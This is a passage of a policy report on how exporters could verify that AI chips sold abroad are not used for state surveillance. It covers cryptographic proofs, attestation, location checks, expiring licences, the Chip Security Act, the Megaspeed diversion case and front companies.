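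**Cryptographic proofs.** A zero-knowledge proof lets someone verify that a calculation is correct without seeing the private data in it. The operator first publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the model's parameters without disclosing them. For each run, the operator can prove that this model produced a certain output from a certain input. A proof of training similarly shows that a declared procedure, applied to a fixed dataset, produced the model. Unlike an enclave, these proofs don't require trusting a chip maker.

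The disadvantage is that the proofs take a long time to compute. In 2024 a system called zkLLM took up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a language model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed a GPU can produce 96 proofs a day, whereas by the earlier estimate it can summarise about 285,000 personal files a day with a smaller model. Proving every summary would therefore take about 3,000 GPUs for each GPU writing summaries. A verifier could reduce that number by asking for proofs of only a random sample, if the operator had committed to all its inputs and outputs beforehand.

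Proofs of training were further from practical use. Kaizen, another system from 2024, took about 15 minutes to prove each training step of an image network with 10 million parameters, with 16 images per step. Training the face-recognition network described earlier would process 800 million images, counting repeats, or 50 million steps of that size. At Kaizen's speed, the proof would take about 1,400 years, while the training itself would take two days. Newer systems may be much faster, but they would have to be many thousands of times faster to be practical.

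Even a proof that took no time or compute to produce would cover only the computation. It could establish which model compared which photograph with which list, and what name it returned. It could not show whether an officer then used the name to return a lost child to her parents or to arrest a man for holding a placard, because neither act happens on the chips. The comparison of warrants with wiretaps goes further than the other checks because it includes a court's decision, which is made outside the machine, but its value depends entirely on the court. If a compliant judge has signed warrants for all 50 journalists, the program will correctly report that the police transcribed no calls without a warrant.

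## What can controls built into the hardware prove or prevent?

Manufacturers could build some checks into the chips, so that an exporter would rely less on what courts, operators and police say. With GPUs that NVIDIA already sells, an exporter could confirm roughly where a chip is and, if the owner configures the machine to allow it, which software is loaded. But the hardware would not show why the police were looking for the people on a watchlist.

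The control that could matter most for human rights is a licence that a chip needs to keep working. An exporter that learned of abuse through other means could decline to renew the licence. Such licences are still only a proposal for AI chips, and the defence bill before the US Congress in December 2026 will probably not require them.

### Which chip is it, and what has it loaded?

Every GPU has a serial number, but anyone can copy it. NVIDIA's recent data centre GPUs also contain a private key, a secret number that should never leave the chip. To check a chip's identity, a verifier sends it a random number. The chip signs the number with its key, and the verifier checks the signature against a certificate from NVIDIA. The number is different each time, so an old signature can't be reused. An inspector might check a sample of 300 serial numbers by hand, but software could check all 35,000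 GPUs at a site if the operator connected them. The signatures would prove that those chips exist and are switched on, but not where they are or who is using them.

Attestation uses a similar key to report on software:

1. The verifier sends a new random number.
2. The machine calculates a hash of the software it loaded at startup. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character of the program.
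3. The hardware signs the hash together with the random number.
4. The verifier checks the signature and compares the hash with those of approved programs.

A GPU's attestation covers its internal control software and security settings. The customer's program starts on the server's main processor, which needs a separate attestation. With both attestations, a verifier could learn that a machine had started an approved number-plate reader. This is better evidence of the computation than a power measurement, because two programs that draw the same power still have different hashes.

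But face-matching software has the same hash whether the police load a list of abducted children or a list of protest organisers. A verifier could also ask for a hash of the watchlist and compare it with the hash of a court-approved list. If a ministry swapped the lists, the hashes would not match. The court would have to approve every change to the list, however.

The owner can also leave attestation switched off, or attest one machine and run the searches on another. To prevent this, the chips would have to block any program the verifier had not approved. NVIDIA's GPUs restrict their internal control software in this way, but they run whatever programs customers write.

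An owner with physical access may be able to forge a chip's answers. Researchers have already broken several confidential computing systems with equipment attached to the server, and a ministry that owned its machines could spend years trying. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone might extract a chip's key and use it to make another device answer in the chip's place. They propose recognising each GPU by a fingerprint of its hardware instead. Their prototype re-identified GPUs with up to 100 per cent accuracy, but only in small tests, so it may not distinguish thousands of chips of the same model.

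### How far away can the chip be?

Satellite positioning is a poor way to locate a GPU. The signals often can't get through data centre walls, and a smuggler can fake them, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains. In 2024 the think tank IAPS recommended measuring signal delay instead, and its *Location Verification for AI Chips* found that a software-only version looked feasible and fairly cheap.

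A "landmark" server at a known location sends a message to the chip, which signs it and sends it back. Since no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a limit on the distance:

distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

The division by two is there because the signal travels both ways. Light covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* gives the example of a chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia. Suppose a landmark in Kuala Lumpur receives the chip's answer after 4 milliseconds:

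200 × 4 ÷ 2 = 400 km

Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is about 1,900 kilometres away, so an answer from there would take at least 19 milliseconds through fibre. A cautious verifier would use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, because a smuggler might have a radio link faster than fibre. That raises the maximum possible distance to 600 kilometres, which still rules out China.

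Real networks are slower than this. Cables take detours, routers hold messages in queues, and the chip needs time to sign its answer. If these add 10 milliseconds, the round trip takes 14 and the limits grow to 1,400 kilometres at fibre speed and 2,100 at the speed of light. Using the speed-of-light limit, the verifier can no longer rule out Hainan. Extra delay can only make a chip look farther away, so a smuggler can't use a slow connection to fake a location close to the landmark. The verifier can reduce the problem by repeating the test, keeping the fastest answer and placing landmarks closer to the chips.

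Subtracting an allowance for the chip's signing time is riskier. If the verifier allows 5 milliseconds and the chip needs only 1, a smuggler can use the other 4 to hide another 400 kilometres of fibre.

The Center for AI Safety, which supports location checks, puts their precision at about 50 miles (80 kilometres). To achieve this with a single landmark, the chip would have to reply within 0.8 milliseconds over fibre. Such a check can show that a chip has left the country, but it can't distinguish an interior ministry's server room from a hospital across town.

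A repressive government also has little reason to move its chips abroad. The checks would be more useful for detecting that a buyer had moved chips from the inspected site to another city.

*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares several ways to verify a chip's location. It finds that signal-delay checks backed by physical inspections are the most robust and feasible, at a "non-trivial" cost. The combination would give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, but CSET warns that its significant shortcomings have received too little attention. A chip that does not respond may be smuggled, broken or unplugged, so someone still has to visit the site to find out which.

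### Seals and limits on connections

Seals can show whether an owner has tampered with a chip. For example, the manufacturer can coat the screws of the chip's case with glitter varnish and photograph the random pattern, which is very hard to copy. An inspector can later compare the seal with the photograph. A stronger design surrounds the electronics with a mesh of fine wires. If someone drills through the mesh, the device erases its keys and can no longer prove its identity.

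Payment terminals and the devices that store banks' cryptographic keys already use tamper-detecting meshes. A GPU is harder to enclose because it can give off more than a kilowatt of heat and technicians need to reach it for repairs. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes a secure enclosure of this kind. The enclosure would make evidence about location and software harder to fake. A breach would suggest tampering, or perhaps a clumsy repair, but would not be evidence of surveillance.

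Another proposal would limit how many chips can work together. The manufacturer would assign each chip to a fixed group before shipping it. After checking each other's identities, chips in the same group could exchange data at full speed. Their connections to everything else would be very slow.

This would hinder the training of large models. Training the national language model described earlier would take a single H100 about 183,000 days. A group of 256 chips would need 714 days, compared with 90 days for 2,030 connected chips. Engineers could recover some of the lost time with training methods that exchange data less often.

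The same limit would barely affect the use of surveillance models. Transcribing a million hours of calls a day takes 100 GPUs, less than half of a single group. The 4,340 GPUs that could track people and objects on all of Moscow's cameras would fit into 17 groups with almost no loss of performance, because each camera's video is a separate job.

### Licences that expire

An expiring licence would work like a prepaid meter:

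1. The manufacturer builds in a counter that the owner can't turn back, and a public key for checking the licensor's signature.
2. The licensor signs a small file that names the chip and grants an allowance, such as 90 days of use.
3. The chip checks the signature and counts down the allowance.
4. When the allowance runs out, the chip slows down or stops until it receives a new file.

The owner could load the file from a memory stick, so the chip would not need an internet connection. A kill switch in the strict sense is a remote command that stops a chip at once. A licensor could only withhold the next file, and the chip would eventually stop. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes geofencing, a related idea, as limiting a chip's behaviour inside and outside set boundaries.

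Some commercial products already use the basic technique. Intel, for example, has sold server processors with extra features that customers unlock by buying a licence. Using it to stop an entire AI chip would be much more drastic. Bill Foster, a physicist and Democratic member of Congress, originally wanted regulators to require something like this. Reuters reported that he planned a bill under which chips would not start up without a proper export licence.

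The table compares the mechanisms with the claims a verifier has to establish. None of the mechanisms establishes who is using the compute or for what purpose.

| Mechanism | Location | Computation | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip identity | Only with a location check | No | In NVIDIA's recent data centre GPUs |
| Attestation | No | Which software started, if the owner allows the check | In current GPUs and server processors, but optional |
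| Signal delay | Country or region | No | Demonstrated on NVIDIA H100s |
| Tamper evidence | Makes other evidence harder to fake | Makes other evidence harder to fake | In payment devices; proposed for GPUs |
| Connection limits | No | Restricts large training runs | Proposed |
| Expiring licence | No | Can stop all work, but can't identify it | Proposed for AI chips |

### NVIDIA's tool and the defence bill

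In December 2025, NVIDIA announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their GPUs across data centres. It could indicate which country a chip was in, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. NVIDIA confirmed this to Reuters but would not say whether the tool could prevent smuggling.

On November 30, 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require "non-US Neocloud providers", which specialise in renting out GPUs, to use Fleet Intelligence. The tool lets them verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. It covers more than 100,000 data centre GPUs so far, while the preliminary agreement with the Emirates alone allowed for up to 500,000 a year.

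TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers* interprets the requirement as covering any non-US cloud company that rents out NVIDIA's data centre GPUs. An interior ministry that bought GPUs for its own use would apparently not have to install the tool. CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the location-check servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. This matters especially for a state-owned cloud company, which might otherwise be reporting on its own government.

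According to *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, BIS required operators seeking validated end user status for a single country to be able to verify that their chips had not left that country, and it named signal delay as one possible method. This requirement very probably ended when BIS rescinded the Diffusion Rule.

Congress may soon require checks on exported chips. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version of the bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. It would give the Commerce Department a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips sent abroad. The mechanism would have to make it possible to reliably verify whether a chip has been "illegally diverted to destinations of concern".

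Periodic on-site audits count as such a mechanism, so the department could satisfy the Act without tracking any signals. Rehman, who has no legal training, points out that "periodic" does not mean unannounced.

On December 3, 2026, Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed a group of chip measures for the annual defence bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal reports that Scott's was the last approval needed to attach the Chip Security Act and two other bills to it (*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). As of December 4, none of this was law, and congressional leaders had not yet released the final text. The Act's chances look good, since Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

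The other two measures also mainly target China. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of chips in the class of NVIDIA's Blackwell to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act would restrict chipmaking equipment. If the Chip Security Act passes, a Gulf ministry might have to show that its GPUs are still in the country, but the quoted requirement does not cover how the ministry uses them.

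A reporting duty could be more useful against repression. The bill as introduced in 2025 would have required exporters to report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or "unauthorized use", according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. If the duty is in the final text and the sale's licence forbids use for repression, an exporter might have to tell BIS about such use, but only if it learned of it.

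### The dispute over "kill switches"

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster, who co-sponsored the Act, told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA's representatives had privately said, "yeah, of course we can do this." They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

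NVIDIA has since made its own location tool mandatory for many customers, so country-level tracking is evidently feasible when customers cooperate. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* cites two sources who say that Alphabet, Google's parent company, uses a similar method to protect its own AI chips from theft. But a state hiding its chips, unlike Alphabet, would have a strong reason to deceive the verifier.

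Security objections to location tracking depend on the mechanism. In *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, Hoefer warns that tracking could create new vulnerabilities and impose major costs on trusted American companies while doing little for enforcement. The Center for AI Safety replies that a signal-delay check needs only a software update. It says the code would be transparent, controlled by the chip's owner, and run through existing GPU management channels.

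That answer is good for location checks, because the chip only has to sign a message, but weaker for expiring licences. An attacker who disabled the licensor's systems could stop every chip that depended on them once the current licences ran out. Anyone who stole the licensor's signing key could keep smuggled chips running.

The Center for AI Safety also says that the Act prohibits kill switches, but it quotes a clause under which the Act "may not be construed as requiring" mechanisms such as a kill switch or geofencing. That clause doesn't forbid them, though the wording may have changed since then.

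Hoefer prefers better customer vetting, closer oversight of resellers, stronger monitoring of cloud services and more diplomacy. For detecting repression, customer vetting and cloud monitoring are more promising than location checks, because they can at least produce evidence about who is using the chips and how.

**Sovereignty.** On July 31, 2025, China's cyber regulator summoned NVIDIA over alleged location tracking and remote shutdown functions in its H20 chips (Schneier, 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*). NVIDIA denied the allegation, which the regulator attributed to unnamed American AI experts. When US lawmakers moved to add the three chip measures to the defence bill in July 2026, Beijing called the curbs a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

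China's objections are unsurprising, since it is the main target of the controls, but a friendly government could have similar worries about expiring licences. If its banks, ministries and hospitals ran on chips that needed American approval every 90 days, the United States would have leverage over it in any later dispute, including one about oil or trade. CSIS asks whether built-in controls would preserve or erode global trust in American technology.

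Supporters could reduce these fears by publishing the code, listing the only permitted grounds for refusing renewal and letting an independent body decide. They could also make the controls optional. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* argues for offering buyers market access in return for accepting security features. But the governments most likely to misuse the chips would also be the most likely to refuse the offer and look for another supplier.

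### Could an expiring licence enforce a human rights condition?

Once an exporter has sold GPUs, it can refuse to sell the buyer more, but the chips it has delivered keep working. Microsoft could do more about Unit 8200 because it could disable the unit's subscriptions. An expiring licence would give an exporter similar power over chips it had already sold.

Suppose a court finds that an interior ministry used imported GPUs to identify peaceful demonstrators. The licensor gives notice, considers the ministry's reply and decides not to renew the licence. With 90-day licences, the chips would run for at most 90 days after that decision, or 45 on average if it came at a random point in the term. Obtaining the court's finding could take far longer. The European Court of Human Rights, for example, ruled in 2023 on an arrest that Russian police made in 2019.

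In the earlier formula for deterrence, a government should hold back if p × L exceeds G. An expiring licence increases L, the loss after being caught, but not p, the chance of being caught. L increases because the government could lose the chips it already has as well as future deliveries.

The threat to withhold licences works badly in a shared cloud. Suppose a site has 35,000 GPUs, of which a ministry uses 100 to transcribe calls and hospitals use 500 to analyse scans. If the licensor withheld licences for the ministry's 100 chips, the operator could move the transcription to other chips. To be certain of stopping it, the licensor would have to shut down the whole site, or 350 chips for every one involved in the abuse. Few licensors would cut off a country's hospitals, and the ministry would know that.

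A better condition would renew the site's licences only if the operator suspended the ministry's access. The hospitals could then continue their work. The operator would need the contractual right to suspend a government customer, which Google and Amazon reportedly gave up under Project Nimbus. The licensor would also need the operator's records to confirm that the ministry had stopped using the site.

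Expiring licences work best where a security agency owns its machines, because refusing renewal would not shut down anyone else's servers. It might still stop the police from transcribing emergency calls, if they used the same GPUs for that. The licensor could therefore renew only as many licences as the transcription required. One GPU can transcribe 10,000 hours of calls a day, so if the police had 100 GPUs, the licensor could let 99 of the licences expire.

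The police could still misuse the remaining GPU. Transcribing two hours of calls a day for each of 50 journalists would take only 1 per cent of its capacity. Rationing could therefore end mass transcription, but not the surveillance of a small group.

Licensing errors would also stop lawful work. If each of a site's 35,000 GPUs needed a weekly licence renewal and one renewal in 10,000 failed, about 180 GPUs would stop each year. With 90-day licences, the number would fall to about 14. A war or a cyber-attack on the licensor could stop far more GPUs by preventing all renewals at once.

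Hospitals could have longer licences, spare licences held by a neutral party, or chips that slow down instead of stopping when a licence expires. The licensor would have to assign these protections to particular chips or sites, and a ministry could try to run its surveillance searches there.

A ministry that lost its licences could also look for other hardware. Replacing 100 GPUs would be fairly easy, and the Xinjiang school ran face recognition on gaming cards. Replacing the roughly 6,580 GPUs needed to describe video from all of Moscow's cameras would be much harder, so the threat of not renewing licences would work best against surveillance on that scale.

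## Could a state escape scrutiny through front companies or separate facilities?

A state could probably keep most surveillance computing away from inspectors. For small tasks such as transcribing calls, it could get a hundred GPUs through a front company, or use machines that the exporter did not sell and has no right to inspect. It could also keep its promise about the imported GPUs by giving them only lawful work, then hand the machines they replace to the police. Analysing video from every camera in a city is harder to hide because it takes thousands of GPUs.

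### Why ownership records fail

NVIDIA sells most of its data centre GPUs through distributors, server makers and cloud companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling*. A seller in this chain may know the next buyer but not the one after that. Individual GPUs are also much harder to trace once they are inside finished servers.

Routine ownership checks begin with company registers, which list the legal owner of the shares, but that owner may be holding them for somebody else. If the owner is another company, the exporter has to look that company up too, perhaps in a country whose register isn't public. A company can also take orders from someone who owns no shares in it, such as its main lender, its only large customer or the ministry that issues its operating permit.

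Rules based on ownership percentages don't solve this problem. The affiliates rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) has suspended covers any company in which organisations on the Entity List hold a combined stake of at least 50 per cent. It would cover a company in which two listed companies held 30 and 25 per cent, but not one in which a single listed company held 49 per cent, even if the other shareholders were too scattered to outvote it.

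Accurate records can also mislead. Inspur, a Chinese technology company, has been on the Entity List since 2023 for supporting the Chinese military. A business-records firm identifies Aivres, a server company in California, as Inspur's subsidiary. *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (The New York Times, 2025) cites legal experts who said Aivres could buy NVIDIA chips freely because it is an American company. Aivres sold most of the GPUs in the early shipments to Megaspeed, the best-documented suspected front company for AI chips.

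### What investigators know about Megaspeed

Megaspeed International, a data centre company based in Singapore, was called 7Road International until March 2023, according to Reuters' *How Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang got entangled in a spy scandal* (2026). Its former parent is a Chinese gaming company whose owners include China's central government and several local governments. Megaspeed became NVIDIA's largest customer in South-East Asia. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates through public records, estimates that Megaspeed imported $4.6 billion of NVIDIA hardware. American investigators suspect that it illegally sent some of the GPUs on to China.

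The US Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024, after its monitoring for diverted chips detected suspicious activity, according to a joint statement published by the Department of Justice (2026). That September, a BIS official visited Megaspeed's data centre in Malaysia because of concerns about how much the company was buying. NVIDIA equipment there was still in its boxes. Unopened equipment can be a warning sign, since a smuggler can show it to inspectors and ship it elsewhere afterwards, but a new data centre may also have machines waiting to be installed.

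The New York Times found more reasons for doubt when it checked addresses listed in records. Megaspeed was owned by a shell company whose address was that of an accounting firm, where staff did not know how to reach the shell company's owner. Customs records showed more than 200 shipments to a Malaysian subsidiary, whose registered address was a dilapidated storefront with a construction company's sign outside. The reporters could not find out where Megaspeed got the money for its purchases.

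Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) quotes Bloomberg as reporting that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 GPUs by November 2025, while NVIDIA had catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 or so might be in China, in storage or at a site that NVIDIA did not visit. Electricity bills could help to narrow this down. At 1.5 kilowatts each, 136,000 working GPUs would draw about 204 megawatts, noticeably more than the roughly 129 megawatts that 86,000 would draw.

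Nobody has publicly proved that Megaspeed diverted any chips. American officials had no conclusive evidence when The New York Times published its investigation in October 2025. BIS put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List in November 2026, citing a "significant risk" of diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that the listing does not state that a diversion took place. The site also found no report of criminal charges against Megaspeed. Malaysia is investigating whether a Megaspeed subsidiary re-exported hardware, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*.

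Megaspeed says it complies with all applicable laws, and it has announced an audit of its inventory. NVIDIA said in 2025 that its staff had visited Megaspeed's sites several times and found no evidence of diversion. NVIDIA's compliance team had concluded that Megaspeed's owner was based outside China and had no Chinese shareholders. Another company in the same listing, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a subsidiary of the Chinese technology group Alibaba, which denies that Apex ever diverted restricted chips.

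Megaspeed's corporate records show that Alice Huang was removed as managing director after eight months. Singapore's government has since said that she had been chief executive, chairwoman and one of the company's key controllers. According to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026), police there found insufficient evidence of offences over suspected false declarations about server purchases, but warned Huang for knowingly giving inaccurate information that played down her role. An exporter relying on the corporate records would have misjudged who was in charge.

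Megaspeed was already under suspicion when it received roughly another billion dollars' worth of NVIDIA technology in the nine months or so after the September 2024 visit. NVIDIA put the company on its "no sell" list in June 2025, the same month that American agents and Singaporean police carried out a second check and interviewed Huang. The Entity List decision came 17 months later.

### A front company that never moves a chip

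Smuggling leaves a gap between the chips a company has bought and the chips it can show. American prosecutors pointed to a similar gap in a separate case about Supermicro servers, alleging that the buyer "did not have the capacity to store or use" the quantities it ordered. A company acting for its own country's police has no such gap, because the GPUs can stay in the declared building for years.

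Its closest parallel is the part of Megaspeed's business that may have been lawful. Megaspeed's data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia appeared to serve customers in China remotely, who could then use the GPUs without importing them. The November 2026 rule on remote access now covers the largest arrangements of this kind, but it does not cover a local software company that transcribes calls for its own country's interior ministry.

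| Evidence | Megaspeed | A company working secretly for its own country's police |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | A shell company registered at an accounting firm | Possibly a real local owner with no recorded tie to the police |
| Money | Billions of dollars from an unexplained source | A few million dollars, perhaps from an ordinary public contract |
| Chips | About 50,000 fewer catalogued than imported | All present |
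| Electricity | Too little for the chips imported, if some have gone | The right amount |
| Customers | Mostly Chinese, according to an employee | The police, under another name or through another company |
| Investigators | American, Singaporean and Malaysian authorities | Authorities of the state under suspicion |

Money is a much weaker clue at this scale. Megaspeed's imports cost about $34,000 per GPU ($4.6 billion ÷ 136,000), so the 100 GPUs needed to transcribe a million hours of calls a day would cost about $3.4 million. Many software companies could raise that without attracting attention, and the extra electricity use would not stand out either.

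A mismatch between the company's stated business and its actual work is a more promising sign of a front. A firm that says it serves call centres should have call centres as customers, staff who deal with them and invoices that match the hours it transcribes. If 95 per cent of its income comes from one public agency, the exporter has a good reason to ask what the agency is buying. A verifier would need the company's accounts to see this, so the sales contract has to include the right to inspect them.

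Several of the warning signs in the Megaspeed case are also common among lawful companies. Start-ups often have a holding company abroad, a nearly empty office and investors who prefer privacy. An exporter that refused every buyer with these features would turn away many honest ones, so it should treat the features as reasons to examine a buyer's accounts and customers.

Losing independent investigators matters more than losing any single clue. In the Megaspeed case, American agents could ask Singapore and Malaysia for help, and neither country was suspected of owning the company. When the suspected user is the local interior ministry, the same government runs the company register, the tax office, the customs service and the police. Foreign suppliers and banks may hold the only financial records that the ministry cannot change.

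### Machines outside the inspected site

A state may not need a front company, because an inspection agreement normally covers only the exported chips and the state could do the work on other machines. It has three obvious sources of such machines or of the models to run on them.

A state could avoid scrutiny by using older, domestic or Chinese hardware. The estimate of 100 GPUs for a million hours of calls was based on NVIDIA's A100, launched in 2020. A state that bought a few hundred of these before the current rules could transcribe its calls without importing more. Huawei's Ascend chips are another option. Tom's Hardware notes that their software is still less mature than NVIDIA's. This is less of a problem for an agency that runs one finished model every day than for a company developing new ones. Gaming cards are enough for small face-recognition systems.

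**A state could train a model at the inspected site and run a copy elsewhere.** A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, is a 140-gigabyte file, which fits on a cheap portable drive. Inspectors could confirm that the declared training took place and that every GPU was still there without detecting that an agency was running a copy across town. The January 2026 rule for chips sold to China restricts such transfers, but enforcing it would require detecting them. This route matters most for a national language model, which takes far more GPUs to train than to run. For speech and face recognition, a state can usually download a model instead.

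**Chips that agencies hold directly.** Government agencies in the Emirates, for example, may import advanced GPUs without a licence and keep them in their own server rooms. Unless the sale included a right of inspection, the exporter knows what it shipped but not how the chips are used.

Splitting the work between sites is harder for the state than using one, because each site needs engineers, security, and a network that brings in the calls or video. City-wide video is the hardest to move because it needs large, permanent connections, whereas an ordinary office building could receive the calls.

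### How clean imports can increase surveillance

Exports can increase surveillance even when every exported chip does lawful work. Suppose a state owns 500 older GPUs. It uses 400 for hospital scans, weather forecasts and tax records, and 100 to transcribe a million hours of calls a day. It then imports 200 newer GPUs, each able to do the work of four older ones, and promises to use them only for lawful purposes.

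The state keeps the promise. It moves all the hospital, weather and tax work to 100 of the new GPUs (400 ÷ 4) and uses the other 100 for new lawful projects. That frees 400 older GPUs, which it gives to the police.

| | Before the import | After the import |
|---|---|---|
| Older GPUs doing lawful work | 400 | 0 |
| Older GPUs transcribing calls | 100 | 500 |
| Imported GPUs doing lawful work | – | 200 |
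| Imported GPUs transcribing calls | – | 0 |
| Calls the police can transcribe each day | 1 million hours | 5 million hours |

Inspectors at the new site could count every chip, read every log and interview every engineer without finding a breach, even though the state's capacity for surveillance had grown fivefold. Economists who study foreign aid call a similar problem fungibility. When a donor pays for a school, for example, the government can spend the money it saves on its army.

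In this case, the exporter has kept its own products out of surveillance, which is enough if that was its only aim. If it wanted to reduce surveillance, it has failed, and its inspections cannot detect that.

### When exports change little

The displacement argument assumes that the police were short of computing. Often they won't be. Let D be the number of older GPUs the police could put to use, S the number available to them without the import, including idle machines, and F the number that the import frees. The growth in surveillance due to the import is then:

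min(D, S + F) − min(D, S)

In the example, D is 500, S is 100 and F is 400, so the import adds 400 GPUs to surveillance. If the state instead recorded only a million hours of calls a day, D would be 100 and the import would add nothing, because the police would already have all the machines they need. If D were still 500 but 200 of the 400 civilian GPUs had been idle, the police could have taken them before the import. S would then be 300 and F would be 200, so the import would account for only half of the growth in surveillance.

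Spare capacity of this kind is probably common for small tasks. A state can process recorded calls at night, when other users need fewer GPUs. A state without idle machines can buy a hundred for a few million dollars. In transcribing calls, reading messages and summarising files, a state is more likely to be limited by access to the data, encryption and the number of officers available to act on the results than by computing power.

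The argument is much stronger for video. Using a model to describe footage from all of Moscow's cameras would take thousands of modern GPUs, or considerably more old ones, and few governments have that many idle. A state that received tens of thousands of new GPUs and moved its banks, telephone companies and universities onto them could free enough older machines to process the video.

Freed machines aren't always put to new use either. Old GPUs need repairs and do less work for each unit of electricity. Where power is scarce, an operator may have to switch them off to run the new ones, so the import frees no old GPUs for other work. An exporter could try to ensure that old GPUs are retired by requiring the buyer to scrap or hand over a matching number. That would prevent the reuse in the example if the buyer declared all its old machines.

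If a state has enough spare capacity to carry out a particular kind of surveillance without exported compute, that surveillance can continue whether the export licence is refused or it is granted and inspectors find no misuse.

### Counting every chip in a country

A verifier can address displacement directly by accounting for the whole country's computing. In the example, the verifier would ask about all 700 GPUs, find 200 with declared work and demand an explanation for the other 500. This would show the verifier which GPUs to investigate, though it would not establish what they were used for.

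A national count would start with sales and customs records, add domestic production and an estimate of smuggled chips, subtract chips that have worn out, and compare the total with what operators declare. Epoch AI (2026), a research group, already does part of this for the largest owners, estimating their holdings from NVIDIA's disclosures, analysts' figures and the owners' capital spending. It helps that four or five customers have provided about half of NVIDIA's data centre revenue. A ministry's order for a few hundred GPUs would be too small to show up in such estimates.

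Smuggling makes any total less certain. Epoch AI used two kinds of evidence to estimate how much restricted computing smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025. Cases of chips leaving legitimate supply chains gave a median equal to about 530,000 H100s, and evidence about sellers inside China gave about 700,000. The two results are close enough to lend each other some support, but the combined 90 per cent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is discovered. Epoch AI's range for that share is 10 to 80 per cent.

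Chips are hardest to count in China and would be easier to count in a country that imports almost all of them under licence. But even if a verifier could count such a country's 100,000 GPUs to within 5 per cent, 5,000 might be missing, and the police need only 100 to transcribe a million hours of calls a day. The count would also leave out gaming cards, and it would leave out Chinese chips unless China supplied its sales records. A national count can therefore limit the largest surveillance projects but not the small ones.

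A one-off count also can't show whether the chips stay in place afterwards. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) relays The Information's report that smugglers installed GPUs for the Chinese AI company DeepSeek in data centres abroad, passed an inspection, then dismantled the machines and shipped them to China. NVIDIA called reports of this kind "far-fetched", according to Tom's Hardware. Repeated counts or location checks would make such a scheme harder.

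### Satellite images and electricity records

Satellite images can reveal a large undeclared data centre from its construction, cooling equipment and power lines, but they would probably miss the small sites that are enough for most surveillance tasks.

Electricity records could also help test whether old machines have been retired. If a government moves its hospital and tax computing to a new site, electricity use at the old site should fall. If it stays level for months, somebody is still using the machines. In the example, the 400 freed GPUs would draw at most 0.6 megawatts, which is too little to detect from space but easy to see on the building's own meter. The exporter would have to make the right to read that meter a condition of the sale, because the state may own the local electricity company.

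Data centre landlords are another possible source of information. They supply the power and floor space, so they may notice that a tenant has far fewer machines than it claims. The landlord Bridge Data Centres removed Megaspeed as a tenant, according to Tom's Hardware. A landlord under a repressive government would be less free to remove a company connected with the police.

### Journalists, researchers and insiders

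Public records can expose even small chip purchases. C4ADS searched Chinese government records and found that universities and research institutions had acquired at least 56 restricted NVIDIA chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026, bundled into much larger contracts. Those 56 chips are about half the number needed to transcribe a million hours of calls a day, so small size alone does not keep a purchase hidden. But C4ADS could count only chips that the documents mentioned, and an interior ministry can classify its contracts.

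Tips from insiders can reveal more, because an insider may know what the machines are for, as the intelligence sources in the Unit 8200 case did. A Singaporean investigation into server fraud began with an anonymous tip rather than a request from another government, according to Fortune (2025). Front companies and separate buildings offer little protection against such tips, because the people who work there know what their work involves.

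An exporter can make tips more likely at little cost by publishing the conditions of the sale and running a reporting channel outside the buyer's country that accepts anonymous evidence. But anyone who reports a secret police project from inside a police state still risks prison, so an absence of tips may mean only that people are afraid. Exporters should check tips against other records, because rivals and foreign intelligence services have reasons to send false ones.

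### Conditions on the state's conduct

An exporter could set conditions on what the state does instead of tracking particular chips. It might sell GPUs only while police obtain a judge's approval for facial recognition searches, publish the number of searches, and run none on footage of peaceful demonstrations. These conditions would apply whatever machines the police use. The European Union's arms export rules already require governments to consider the recipient country's attitude to human rights.

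A state cannot evade such a condition by using a front company, a second data centre, or old or Chinese GPUs. The evidence is also easier to obtain, because arrests, trials and laws leave traces outside the machines. The European Court of Human Rights found a violation in the case of the Moscow demonstrator without anyone having to identify the chips used for the face search. Such a condition raises p, the chance of being caught, in the earlier formula for deterrence.

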